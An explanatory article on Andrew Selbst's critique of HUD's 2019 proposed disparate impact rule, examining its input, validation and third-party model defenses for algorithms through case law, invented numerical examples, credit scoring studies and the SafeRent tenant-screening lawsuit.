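# Andrew Selbst's critique of HUD's 2019 disparate impact proposal and its defenses for algorithms

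## Housing discrimination law before 2019 and the change HUD proposed

On August 19, 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces federal housing discrimination law, proposed a new test for lawsuits over unintentional discrimination. In these cases, a landlord, lender or insurer harms a racial or other protected group, but nobody can show that it meant to. The proposal gave defendants several new ways to win, including three for those who had relied on an algorithm. The same day, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst published an article in the online magazine Slate, "A New HUD Rule Would Effectively Encourage Discrimination by Algorithm". He argued that HUD had misunderstood how machine learning discriminates, and that the rule would in effect encourage companies to discriminate by algorithm. The public had 60 days, until October 18, to send HUD comments, and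 Selbst urged his readers to do so.

*Andrew Selbst CV* lists Selbst's posts at the time as postdoctoral scholar at Data & Society, a think tank in New York, and visiting fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project. He had designed computer chips before law school. He and Solon Barocas had also written "Big Data's Disparate Impact" (2016), an article on discrimination by data mining. In October, he followed his own advice about comments and filed one with the law professor Michele Gilman.

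### The Fair Housing Act and disparate impact

Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968, shortly after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), usually known as *Inclusive Communities*, the U.S. Supreme Court traced the law to a presidential commission that had named residential segregation as a significant cause of urban unrest in the 1960s. The act forbids anyone to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race, color, religion, sex, familial status or national origin. Other provisions cover disability, mortgage lending and related transactions. A group that shares one of these traits is called a protected class.

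A landlord who turns Black applicants away because they are Black is discriminating on purpose, which lawyers call disparate treatment. To prove disparate impact, which HUD also calls discriminatory effect, a plaintiff must show that a practice has an unjustified unequal effect on a protected class, but does not have to prove intent. The idea comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required its manual laborers to have a high school diploma and pass two intelligence tests. The plaintiffs did not contest a finding that the company had no racial purpose, but the company still lost because it could not show that diplomas or test scores were related to how well people did the work.

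Housing cases follow the same pattern. HUD's *Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Discriminatory Effects Standard* (2013) gives the example of a mobile home park that limited each home to three people. The limit applied to everybody, but it excluded families with children at more than four times the rate of other households.

Many ordinary requirements have unequal effects, and most of them are legal. So the arguments in this area are mostly about who has to justify a practice, at what point in the lawsuit, and how well.

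### The 2013 rule

By 2013, eleven federal appeals courts had accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but they used different methods of proof. HUD's 2013 rule set a uniform three-step test.

The plaintiff first had to make a prima facie case by proving that a practice caused, or predictably would cause, a discriminatory effect. The burden then moved to the defendant, who had to prove that the practice was "necessary to achieve one or more substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests". If the defendant did so, the plaintiff could still win by proving that there was a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that would serve the same interest with a smaller unequal effect.

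HUD meant the defendant's step to be hard to satisfy. Some commenters had asked for softer wording, such as requiring only that a practice be "rationally related" to a legitimate goal, but HUD kept "necessary". It counted an interest as substantial only if it was a core interest of the organization and directly related to what the organization does. Defendants had to provide evidence, not speculation. One commenter wanted HUD to presume that rental history, credit checks and similar tenant-screening criteria were justified, but HUD declined and left them to be argued case by case. It also refused to set a minimum size for the disparity, though another commenter had suggested 20 percent.

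Courts had disagreed over whether the plaintiff must prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed or the defendant must prove that none did. Most courts that used a burden-shifting test put the burden on the plaintiff. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, put it on the defendant, and HUD's own administrative judges had done both. HUD put the burden on the plaintiff, but made it somewhat easier to meet by not requiring that the alternative be "equally effective". That phrase came from *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), an employment decision that Congress had since partly overridden. HUD thought the phrase suited housing even less than employment, because so many housing practices are hard to quantify. HUD (2023) eventually reinstated this three-step test.

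### Inclusive Communities

The dispute that reached the Supreme Court was about where to build low-income housing in Dallas. A nonprofit, the Inclusive Communities Project, sued the Texas agency that gives federal tax credits to developers. The agency had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed non-elderly units in areas where fewer than a tenth of residents were white, and for 37.4% in areas at least nine-tenths white. The nonprofit argued that this kept the city segregated. The trial judge ruled against the agency because it had not proved that it lacked a less discriminatory alternative. The appeals court reversed because HUD had since issued its 2013 rule, which required the nonprofit to prove that such an alternative existed.

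The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion relied on the act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which refers to results rather than motives. It also relied on the fact that Congress left the key wording unchanged when it amended the act in 1988, knowing that nine appeals courts had already read it to allow such claims.

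Kennedy placed limits on disparate impact claims. A statistical gap is not enough, and the plaintiff must identify a policy that causes it, a requirement he called "robust causality". He wanted judges to examine the prima facie case carefully and resolve these suits promptly. Otherwise, he worried, landlords and public agencies would adopt racial quotas to protect themselves, which would raise constitutional problems. He also limited the law's reach to "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", a phrase he took from *Griggs*.

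He also wrote that housing authorities and developers may keep a policy "if they can prove it is necessary to achieve a valid interest". That is very close to the defendant's step in the 2013 rule, which the opinion describes without criticism.

### What HUD proposed in 2019

HUD presented its new test as a way of bringing the regulation into "closer alignment" with Inclusive Communities. A plaintiff would have to allege facts in the complaint supporting each of five elements:

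1. The policy is "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary to achieve a valid interest or legitimate objective". Profit is among HUD's examples of such an objective.
2. A robust causal link connects the policy to a disparate impact on a protected class, and the policy is the direct cause.
3. The disparity harms members of the protected class as a group. A plaintiff who merely belongs to the class and suffered some harm does not satisfy this.
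4. The disparity is significant, which HUD explained as material and not the product of chance.
5. The disparate impact is directly linked to the plaintiff's own injury.

The causation element has a clear basis in Kennedy's opinion, but the element about arbitrary policies has a much weaker one. Kennedy used the *Griggs* phrase to describe which policies break the law, and in *Griggs* itself the employer lost because it could not justify its requirements. HUD instead required the plaintiff to plead that the policy fit the phrase before the defendant had explained anything. HUD did have appellate support from *Ellis v. City of Minneapolis* (2017), in which the Eighth Circuit dismissed a challenge to a city housing code because the plaintiffs never explained how the code was arbitrary or unnecessary.

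HUD acknowledged that a plaintiff will sometimes not know what reason the defendant will give for a policy. HUD wrote that the plaintiff could in that case allege that the policy "advances no obvious legitimate objective". But if the policy looked legitimate on its face, the plaintiff had to allege facts to the contrary.

The proposal would also change what each side had to prove at trial if a case survived this stage. The plaintiff would have to prove causation, group harm, significance and the link to the injury. The defendant could respond with evidence that the policy "advances a valid interest", without having to prove that the policy was necessary. The plaintiff would then have to prove that a less discriminatory alternative would work equally well without imposing materially greater costs or other material burdens on the defendant. HUD cited *Wards Cove* for this requirement, although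 it had rejected that decision's "equally effective" wording six years earlier.

All of this applied to any policy, whether or not it involved a computer. Defendants who used a model could also escape liability by showing that its inputs contained no close stand-ins for a protected trait, that a neutral expert had validated it, or that a recognized outside company had supplied it. The think tank Brookings argued in *Why a proposed HUD rule could worsen algorithm-driven housing discrimination* that even the general pleading requirements would be particularly hard to meet in cases about algorithms. Secrecy is one likely reason. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at the University of Maryland, told the regulatory news service MLex that he expected advocates to have trouble getting past trade secrecy to show that a model was skewed. MLex included his comments in *Critics say US housing authority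 wants to legalize algorithmic discrimination* (2019), which appeared the day HUD published the proposal.

### The same cut-off under both tests

Suppose a landlord accepts only applicants who score above a certain number on a screening report, and 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants do. The landlord rejects a Black applicant because of her score, and she decides to sue.

Under the 2013 rule, she has to prove the gap and prove that the cut-off causes it, rather than, for example, a difference in how many people finish the application. The landlord then has to prove that the cut-off is necessary to a substantial interest. Getting the rent paid is presumably such an interest, but he needs evidence that this score, at this level, is necessary for it. If he bought the report because other landlords use it and never checked whether low scorers miss more payments, he may well lose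 here. If he has the evidence, she can propose an alternative. Perhaps a lower cut-off combined with a check of past rent payments would admit 58% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, while missed payments would rise from 4% to 4.5%. She can argue that this still serves his interest in getting paid, and a court could agree.

Under the 2019 proposal, her first problem is the complaint, which must include facts suggesting that the cut-off is arbitrary and unnecessary. She can't rely on the allowance for policies with no obvious purpose, because screening for people who will pay the rent is a legitimate objective on its face. The best evidence is the landlord's payment records, which she would normally get through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents. Discovery comes after the complaint has survived, so a landlord who never checked whether the score works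 might never have to admit it.

If she gets past that stage, the landlord only has to produce evidence that the cut-off advances his interest in collecting rent. Her alternative is now less likely to succeed, because he can argue that an extra half a percentage point of missed payments makes it not equally effective, and he can also object to the cost of checking payment histories. If a model produces the score, he can also raise the three special defenses.

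The numbers are invented, and a strong case could succeed under either test. The proposal would matter most when the landlord's justification is weak and only he knows it.

### Did the burden move to the tenant?

Selbst's general objection to the proposal, aside from machine learning, was that it shifted the burden from the landlord to the tenant. Under existing law, as he described it, a landlord whose policy had a disparate impact had to defend it as the least discriminatory option available.

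Under HUD's 2013 rule, the plaintiff already had to prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed. The regulation is easy to misread as putting that burden on the defendant, because it first defines a "legally sufficient justification" as a practice that is necessary and whose purpose no less discriminatory practice could serve, and only later assigns proof of the second part to the plaintiff. According to MLex, HUD's general counsel, Paul Compton, similarly told reporters that under current law defendants had to show there was "nothing else they could have done that suited their purposes".

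Under HUD's proposal, defendants such as landlords would no longer have to prove that their policies were necessary, and that is enough to support Selbst's objection. Compton described the change in much the same terms as Selbst, saying that the plaintiff would now have to show that the requirements were artificial and "really weren't needed". This is a good description of what the plaintiff would have to allege in the complaint, but it is less accurate about the trial. HUD's text did not list arbitrariness among the things the plaintiff must prove at trial. Once the defendant had produced evidence of a valid interest, the outcome would depend on whether an equally effective alternative existed.

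Selbst also attributes to HUD a phrase about protecting "profit-related decisions" that Kennedy wrote. Kennedy was summarizing the limits that earlier employment and age discrimination cases had placed on disparate impact, and HUD quoted him to justify the defenses for algorithms. But HUD did add "profit" to the regulation itself, as an example of an objective that can make a policy legitimate. It had earlier refused a commenter's request that the 2013 rule expressly state that increasing profits is a legitimate interest.

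## The defense based on a model's inputs

Two of HUD's three defenses for algorithms depended on a model's inputs. A landlord or lender would do its own analysis of the model under the input defense, or rely on a neutral expert's analysis under the validation defense. Selbst counted only two defenses in the proposal, apparently because he treated these as one. HUD also described them as similar.

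### What the defendant had to show

Both defenses applied when a plaintiff blamed a disparity on a model, "such as a risk assessment algorithm". For the input defense, HUD required the defendant to do three things:

1. Provide the "material factors" that make up the model's inputs.
2. Show that these factors do not rely "in any material part" on "substitutes or close proxies for protected classes".
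3. Show that the model is "predictive of credit risk or other similar valid objective".

A proxy is data that stands in for a protected trait, as a ZIP code can for race in a segregated city. A lender that used ZIP codes might well fail at the second step, while one that used income, debts and payment history would probably pass. The defendant did not have to reveal how the model weighted or combined its factors, or check whether the model approved some groups more often than others.

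The validation defense required an "objective and unbiased neutral third party" to have analyzed the model and found that it was empirically derived, statistically sound and accurate, and that none of its factors relied in any material part on close proxies for protected classes. HUD did not specify which tests the third party should run, whose data it should use, or how recent the analysis had to be. These details matter because a model that works well for applicants in one city can work badly in another, or in the same city a few years later.

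HUD took some of this wording from credit regulation, where it has a much smaller effect. Rieke, Koepke and Janardan (2019), in *Comments to the Department of Housing and Urban Development on Disparate Impact*, wrote for Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights. They pointed out that Regulation B, a federal rule on credit discrimination, lets a lender with an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system consider an applicant's age, but does not give the lender immunity from disparate impact claims.

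### When the defendant could use it, and what it was worth

A defendant could raise either defense early. HUD mentioned a motion to dismiss, which tests whether the complaint alleges enough, and a motion for summary judgment, in which the defendant can present outside evidence and win without a trial. If the case went to trial, the defendant could raise the defense again by proving the same things there.

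HUD wrote in the preamble, the explanation published with the proposed regulation, that the input defense would fail if the plaintiff showed that the defendant's analysis was "somehow flawed", for example by showing that a factor in the model "is correlated with a protected class". Against the validation defense, the plaintiff could show that the expert was not neutral, that the analysis was incomplete, or that it was otherwise not enough to justify the defendant's use of the model.

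But if the plaintiff's response failed, the case was over. HUD called each of these defenses "a complete defense" and listed it as an alternative to rebutting the plaintiff's evidence or her proposed substitute for the policy. A rejected tenant might prove that another screening method would collect the same rent at the same cost and accept many more Black applicants. She could win with that evidence under the ordinary part of the proposal, but she would lose if the landlord had established the input defense.

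The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that the use of an algorithm "would kill the lawsuit entirely" rather than just be something for the court to consider. Rodriguez (2020) also concluded in *All Data Is Not Credit Data* that the proposal would effectively let lenders avoid liability for disparate impact caused by algorithms.

### Why HUD wanted the defenses

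Some commenters had asked HUD for a safe harbor, a guarantee against liability, for the complicated models that lenders and others use to assess risk. HUD agreed that disparate impact law was important for finding factors that make a model discriminate. But it also thought models could be "an invaluable tool in extending access to credit" to underserved communities, and that companies needed more guidance on how to defend them. It denied giving users of algorithms a special exemption.

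Some evidence supports the point about access. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) concluded that credit scoring had probably made credit cheaper and more available, but found no clear evidence that the groups that had historically borrowed least benefited disproportionately. Differences between groups in the use of credit had mostly changed little or had widened. Even if models do widen access, that doesn't by itself justify keeping a model when another would work as well and exclude fewer people.

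HUD's other argument was about causation. *Inclusive Communities* requires a "robust causal link" between the use of the model and the disparity, and HUD wrote that a successful defense would show there was none. The defendant could "break down the model piece-by-piece" and show that no factor was the cause, a step that Selbst attacked.

### Selbst's objection

Machine learning models find patterns in combinations of features. Selbst argued that someone who examines the features one at a time can therefore miss the discrimination altogether. His examples were the music people stream and the bars they visit. Plenty of people of every race listen to any given genre, and a list of bar visits does not look like a record of race. A model that has both, along with many other small facts, may still sort people largely by race.

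He also pointed out that a model's inputs only partly explain what it does. The result also depends on how the people who build it define the problem, which training data (the past examples the model learns from) they choose, and the social context in which they make these choices.

Selbst had been making this argument for several years. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) called for a "wholesale reexamination" of what discrimination and fairness mean. They had summarized the article in testimony on hiring to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) says that discrimination of this sort is almost always "an emergent property of the data mining process", so its source can be unusually hard to find.

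They went through the process step by step. An employer first has to turn "good employee" into something measurable, and different definitions can affect protected groups differently. The model then learns from past examples. If a manager gave disabled workers worse reviews than they deserved, the model will treat those reviews as accurate. Some groups may also have too few examples for the model to learn what predicts their success. The data may also be too coarse. For example, a model that relies on a university's reputation will miss capable people who went elsewhere, and some protected groups are less likely to have attended famous universities.

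The same things can go wrong in housing. Suppose a property manager reports white tenants' late payments only after a month but Black tenants' after a week. A model trained on these reports could accurately predict who will get reported. The landlord could call the model predictive, and a list of its inputs would not reveal the problem.

Barocas and Selbst found proxies the hardest problem for the law to handle. In their example, Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Evolv dropped it because residential segregation could make distance a proxy for race. Using distance would have made the model more accurate, and Barocas and Selbst warned that a court might well accept such a model under existing employment law.

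Even without HUD's proposal, a plaintiff could have trouble challenging an accurate model. But under the 2013 rule, a plaintiff in a housing case could still try to prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed, and a complete defense would take away that chance.

### Two invented models

Both of the following cases use invented numbers. In the first, a landlord's model has two facts about each applicant: whether she streams a certain kind of music and whether she visits a certain kind of bar. Half of group A and half of group B stream the music. Half of each group visit the bars. The groups differ only in how the two habits go together:

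| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Music and bars | 40% | 10% |
| Music only | 10% | 40% |
| Bars only | 10% | 40% |
| Neither | 40% | 10% |

Suppose past tenants who gave the same yes-or-no answer to both questions paid their rent more reliably, so the model accepts applicants whose answers match. It accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

Each habit on its own has exactly zero correlation with group membership, so a defendant who checked the inputs separately would find nothing wrong with either. But the rule that combines them causes the entire 60-point gap. It is therefore invalid to infer, as HUD does, that a model did not cause a disparity just because no single factor did.

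This is an extreme case, and real data will rarely be this neat. A simple scorecard that adds points for each answer could not express the matching rule, but a decision tree or a neural network could.

The second model is more ordinary and needs no complicated algorithm. It uses ten yes/no traits, each present in 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and independent of the others within each group. The landlord accepts anyone with at least six of them, so about 63% of group A and about 17% of group B qualify.

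Each trait is only a weak clue to someone's group. If the groups are the same size, guessing from one trait is right 60% of the time, and few people would call that trait a close proxy. Guessing from all ten is right about 73% of the time. The groups' acceptance rates differ by 46 points, although the groups differ by only 20 points on each trait. A defendant could go through all ten inputs and truthfully report that none is a close proxy, without mentioning their combined effect.

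### "Close proxy" or merely "correlated"

HUD's preamble makes Selbst's objection somewhat weaker. The regulation refers to "substitutes or close proxies", but the preamble would let a plaintiff rebut the input defense by showing that a factor is correlated with a protected class, which is a much looser standard. If musical taste is correlated with race, a plaintiff could use that correlation to defeat the defense in Selbst's example. She could do the same with any of the ten traits in the second model.

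The plaintiff could not show such a correlation with the matching rule, because neither habit is correlated with the group. She might still argue that the defendant's analysis was "somehow flawed" because it ignored combinations, since HUD offered correlation only as an example of a flaw. The defendant would answer that the regulation concerns factors and that it had addressed every factor. A court could rule for either side, but the defendant could rely on the regulation's text, while the plaintiff would have only the preamble.

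Taking the preamble literally would also make the defense very narrow. Income, debt and credit scores all correlate with race to some extent, so if any correlation defeats the defense, hardly any useful model would qualify. HUD presumably didn't intend this, so a judge would have to decide how much correlation is too much.

Rieke and colleagues objected that HUD had not defined a close proxy or explained how to measure one, and predicted that courts would have to settle statistical disputes on which even experts disagreed. HUD had asked the public whether it should define several terms, including "algorithmic model" and "material part", but "close proxy" was not among its examples. In 2016, when insurers wanted a safe harbor, HUD had itself made a similar argument against safe harbors, saying that it could not define the exempt practices precisely enough to avoid case-by-case disputes.

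*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper by a researcher at the online lender Upstart, distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are sets of features. Lenders commonly review features individually, and some sort them into green, yellow and red lists, but they still have no agreed threshold for how strong a feature's association with a protected characteristic can be. They generally accept credit scores even though the scores clearly differ between groups.

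Sharma's own test shows why it's hard to choose a threshold. It looks for the value, or range of values, of a feature that is most revealing about group membership, because an average over everyone can hide a small but very revealing pocket. It then flags the feature if the group's share among people with that value reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. Take B = 19. For a group that makes up half of applicants, the threshold is 95%. For a group that makes up 3%, it is only 37%. If a lender instead used 95% for everybody, a value would have to be about 614 times more common in the smaller group than outside it before the lender noticed anything. So a feature can be a close proxy for one protected class and not for another, depending partly on a number that the lender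 picks.

Even this test detects only simple proxies. Both habits in the matching example would pass it, because each is equally common in the two groups.

### Deliberate discrimination

Selbst also warned that malicious users could hide deliberate discrimination behind a model with innocent-looking inputs. In 2015, Barocas and Selbst had thought this deserved less attention than unintentional discrimination, because intent was already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from building an elaborate model to conceal it. HUD's proposal would have made the effort more worthwhile by giving anyone who succeeded a complete defense against disparate impact claims.

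The defense would not have made deliberate discrimination legal. The new defenses applied only to claims about discriminatory effects, so a landlord who chose a model's inputs in order to keep out Black tenants would still be violating the Fair Housing Act. The 2013 rule expressly barred defendants from using a justification for a discriminatory effect to answer a claim of intentional discrimination. HUD left that provision out of its replacement, but the limits of the defenses led to the same result.

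Motive is hard to prove because an applicant who sees only a rejection is unlikely to find out why the landlord chose those traits. Disparate impact claims can catch hidden prejudice without proof of motive, and Kennedy gave this as one of their uses in *Inclusive Communities*. With the input defense in place, the applicant would need evidence of motive, such as an incriminating email.

### What credit scoring data show

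Rieke and colleagues used credit scoring to argue that a model can have discriminatory effects without any close proxies among its inputs. They cited a 2007 Federal Reserve report that Congress had ordered and that HUD's own fair housing office had consulted on. Federal Reserve staff matched the credit records of 301,536 people with race, sex and age data from the Social Security Administration. They also built their own scoring model, choosing 19 credit characteristics out of 312.

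On a scale from 1 to 100 that ranks people against the whole sample, one commercial score averaged 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people.

A characteristic that predicts default only because it reveals race should stop predicting it when everyone in the sample is the same race. To look for such proxies, Federal Reserve staff recalculated their model's weights using only white people, and in another version included race explicitly. The scores barely changed, and the Federal Reserve concluded that none of the characteristics was, to any substantive degree, a proxy for race or ethnicity. Length of credit history was a partial proxy for age, the finding that Rieke and colleagues emphasized. But age is not a protected class under the Fair Housing Act, so the racial gap is better evidence for their argument.

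The staff also tried something close to HUD's piece-by-piece analysis, removing one characteristic at a time, rebuilding the model, and checking how much each group's average score moved. It typically moved by one point or less, because the characteristics overlap so much that the others make up for the missing one. The exception was the average age of a person's accounts in the part of the model for people with clean records. Without it, average scores there rose by 5.4 points for people under 30 and 6.7 points for recent immigrants.

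The model produces the racial gap from its input factors, yet a lender could use these results to argue that almost no single factor causes it. This is good evidence against HUD's method of finding causes.

The staff's study is weaker evidence for Selbst's worry about hidden combinations. The staff recalculated the weights of the whole model, so the scores should have shifted if several characteristics had together been substituting for race, and they did not. But a model with 19 characteristics is much simpler than one that searches through thousands. The gap between Black and white average scores also does not prove unlawful discrimination. In every group, borrowers with higher scores had fewer serious delinquencies, and Black borrowers on average had more payment problems than others with the same score. The gap shrank by more than half once the staff accounted for age, sex, marital status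 and neighborhood characteristics such as income.

The Federal Reserve described two ways a statistically sound model could still have an avoidable disparate impact. A variable could be predictive mainly because it is a proxy, or a different model could meet the same business goal with less discriminatory effect. HUD's input defense dealt with proxies but did not address the possibility of a less discriminatory model.

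Rieke and colleagues also pointed to HUD's own case against Facebook. Earlier in 2019, HUD had accused the company of violating the Fair Housing Act, partly over how its system chose which users would see housing ads. Facebook did not collect its users' race, but the system could still show ads to racially skewed audiences. Rieke and colleagues found it hard to see how HUD could make such a case under its proposal.

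### A lender's full set of inputs

Researchers rarely see every input to a lender's model, but Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) did in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, which studied 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. These were unsecured loans rather than mortgages. The platform's model did not use race or gender, so the platform estimated both from names and, for race, addresses.

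The researchers compared how profitable the loans were. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns, and a group that earns the lender more is probably paying too much. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The lender wanted higher returns on riskier loans, but this did not explain the differences, since men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups, yet their loans returned less.

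The platform would not release its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs, again without race or gender. Their model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Critics of algorithmic lending would probably have expected Black borrowers to be overcharged. The data cover only people who got loans, so they can't show whether the platform wrongly rejected others.

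The error for women is close to the opposite of proxy discrimination. Women repaid more reliably than the model predicted from their records, and the model could have learned this if it had been better able to infer gender from its inputs. Coots and colleagues found that adding race and gender would correct the errors, but fair lending law prohibits lenders from using them. Removing close proxies for gender would not help and might make the error worse. Under HUD's proposal, a mortgage lender with the same problem could have won by listing its inputs and showing that none was a close proxy for sex and that the model predicted default, even while it overcharged women.

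## The defense for models supplied by a third party

Unlike the input and validation defenses, the third-party model defense did not require anyone to examine the model. A landlord who bought a standard screening tool and used it in the ordinary way could win a disparate impact case without knowing what was in the tool.

### What the defendant had to show

HUD put the defense in section 100.500(c)(2)(ii) of its proposed regulation. The defendant had to show three things:

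1. A "recognized third party that determines industry standards" produces, maintains or distributes the model.
2. The defendant does not determine the inputs and methods within the model.
3. The defendant is using the model as the third party intended.

None of these conditions concerns whether the model predicts anything or contains proxies for race. HUD introduced its algorithm defenses as ways for defendants to show that their models achieve "legitimate objectives", but a landlord might have satisfied this defense with a purchase contract and the vendor's manual.

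HUD did not explain who has to recognize the third party, or how a company comes to determine industry standards. The preamble makes this less clear. One passage requires only that a recognized third party be responsible for creating or maintaining the model, while another requires the defendant to show that using the model is "standard in the industry". A model from a software company with a few hundred customers might meet the first requirement but not the second.

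The plaintiff could respond that she was challenging the defendant's "unique use or misuse" of the model, and not the standard model alone. This would help her against a landlord who chose tenants with a score designed for credit cards, or who set a cut-off far above the one the vendor recommended. But if the vendor leaves the cut-off to its customers, a landlord who picks one is using the model as intended. Her case would also be harder if many landlords used the tool in the same way, although the tool would then affect more people.

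Selbst wrote that companies using third-party models would be "immunized from any discrimination claim". That is too broad, because the defense, like the other two, did not cover intentional discrimination. EFF described the proposal more accurately, as protection from lawsuits over an "unjustified discriminatory effect". HUD also interpreted only the federal act, so claims under state discrimination laws would have remained.

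### HUD's reasons for protecting the user

HUD compared this defense with another in the proposal, for defendants whose choices are limited by a law or a court order. It thought that in both situations the defendant may not be the party responsible for the disparity. The comparison isn't very good, because a landlord has to obey the law but can stop buying a score.

HUD's better argument was that a landlord may not have access to the reasons for a model's factors, or even to the factors themselves, so he could lose although there was a "perfectly rational reason" for using them. This is a real difficulty for someone who rents out ten apartments and has to prove that a secret score is necessary. But the rejected tenant knows even less about the score, and the landlord at least chose the vendor. He could have asked before signing the contract whether the vendor had ever compared rejection rates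 between groups, and landlords have more reason to ask this if they can lose in court.

HUD also argued that a successful suit against one landlord would remove the model only from that landlord's buildings, while a successful suit against the model's designer would remove the disparate impact "from the industry as a whole". That is a good reason to let people sue vendors, but a much weaker reason to protect landlords, because a plaintiff can sue both in the same case.

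HUD also did not propose to make vendors easier to sue. A vendor could presumably raise the input defense itself. If a model discriminated through a combination of innocent-looking inputs, the applicant might lose to the landlord because the landlord hadn't designed the model, and then lose to the vendor because no single input was a close proxy for a protected characteristic.

### Industry standards and local conditions

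Selbst objected that the industry standards HUD relied on did not exist. If he was right, no vendor would have qualified under a strict reading of the regulation, and the defense would have been useless. More likely, judges would have accepted that a vendor with enough customers set the standard. HUD may have been thinking of credit scores, which most lenders buy from a few companies. But a product can become standard because it is cheap or predicts defaults well, without anyone having checked it for discrimination.

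Selbst did not expect the industry's own work on AI ethics to solve this, because he thought that work relied on overly simple assumptions. He disclosed a connection to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded to work on such questions.

Selbst's main objection was that discrimination depends on context, so a correction that works in one city can fail in another. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) had called this problem the "portability trap": an algorithmic solution designed for one social setting may be misleading or harmful when used in another.

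Programmers like code they can reuse. In machine learning, they classify problems by task, so predicting who will commit another crime and predicting who will default on a loan can look like the same yes-or-no problem. Selbst and colleagues found the same habit in research on fairness. Some researchers choose one mathematical definition of fairness and build it into the model alongside accuracy, while others alter the training data. One paper describes a "fair wrapper" that is supposed to fit around any classifier.

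These methods all depend on assumptions, such as that the recorded data are close to the facts that matter, or that the groups are, on the whole, alike with respect to the task. Either assumption may be true in one place and false in another, even within a single field. Selbst and colleagues gave the example of courts in different jurisdictions, where local concerns about fairness may differ too much for a system to transfer well.

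Some evidence from industry suggests that corrections are hard to reuse. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) cites research in which practitioners struggled to adapt off-the-shelf fairness toolkits to their own models or uses. This only partly supports Selbst's point, since a toolkit can also be awkward to use for ordinary software reasons.

To see how the problem could arise in housing, suppose a vendor sells a tool that rejects anyone with an eviction filing, meaning that a landlord has at some point gone to court to evict them. In one city, 10% of group A and 10% of group B have a filing. In another, the figures are 10% and 25%. With the same code and inputs, the tool rejects both groups at the same rate in the first city but rejects group B two and a half times as often as group A in the second.

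Now suppose the vendor finds out about the second city and corrects the tool. Many of the filings there never led to a judgment against the tenant, so the new version counts only those that did:

| Share rejected | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First city, any filing | 10% | 10% |
| First city, judgments only | 4% | 8% |
| Second city, any filing | 10% | 25% |
| Second city, judgments only | 6% | 6% |

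The correction removes the gap in the second city but creates one in the first, where more of group A's cases ended without a judgment. A vendor that ships one version nationwide will therefore have a disparity in one of the two cities, with or without the correction.

Under the third-party model defense, a landlord in the city with the disparity could still have won, because he bought a standard product and used it as intended. The plaintiff might argue that using it in that city was a misuse, but that would be hard to argue if the vendor sold it there.

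The example also weakens HUD's argument that a suit against the vendor would fix the whole industry. The vendor could point to cities where its tool produces no gap, and a single nationwide change might make things worse for someone else. However, the vendor is better placed than any landlord to compare cities and adjust the tool for each.

Even a vendor that does this can't guarantee the result by itself. Selbst and colleagues discussed courts that give judges a risk score for each defendant. The designer may promise that racial disparities will stay below a limit if judges use certain thresholds, but the promise can fail when judges follow the score only some of the time. A vendor's promise can fail in the same way when a landlord picks his own cut-off or makes exceptions for some applicants.

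Selbst also objected that methods for correcting discrimination need demographic data. Filling in the table above, for example, requires knowing, or at least estimating, which group each applicant belonged to. HUD proposed to state in its regulations that nothing in them "requires or encourages" collecting such data, and that nobody could hold the lack of it against a party. HUD connected this to the Supreme Court's warning about racial quotas. The proposal did not forbid vendors to collect the data, but it would have given a vendor that preferred not to know about a disparity a good excuse for not collecting it.

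Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at Data & Society, told MLex that the proposal created a "perverse incentive to actually not ask about discrimination". He argued that landlords could rely on a vendor's assurances and that the vendor would have no reason to check whether they were true. He was right about the landlords, but a vendor would still have a reason to check if tenants could sue it. HUD's argument also depends on tenants being able to sue the vendor.

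### Suing the vendor: SafeRent

When HUD published its proposal, some legal authority supported such suits. Earlier in 2019, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut had refused to dismiss a Fair Housing Act claim against CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, a tenant-screening company. The company later renamed itself SafeRent Solutions and was sued again in Massachusetts over a different product.

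Mary Louis, a Black woman whose housing voucher paid about 69% of her rent, applied for an apartment that Metropolitan Management Group managed. Metropolitan rejected her because of her SafeRent Score, a number from 200 to 800 based on credit history, eviction history and other records. When she offered references from landlords and an employer, Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not "override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She rented another apartment for $200 a month more.

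Louis, another rejected applicant, and a local agency that helps people find housing sued both companies. They alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants received disproportionately low scores, partly because the scoring counted debts unrelated to rent. It also did not account for vouchers, although these guarantee the landlord at least part of the rent.

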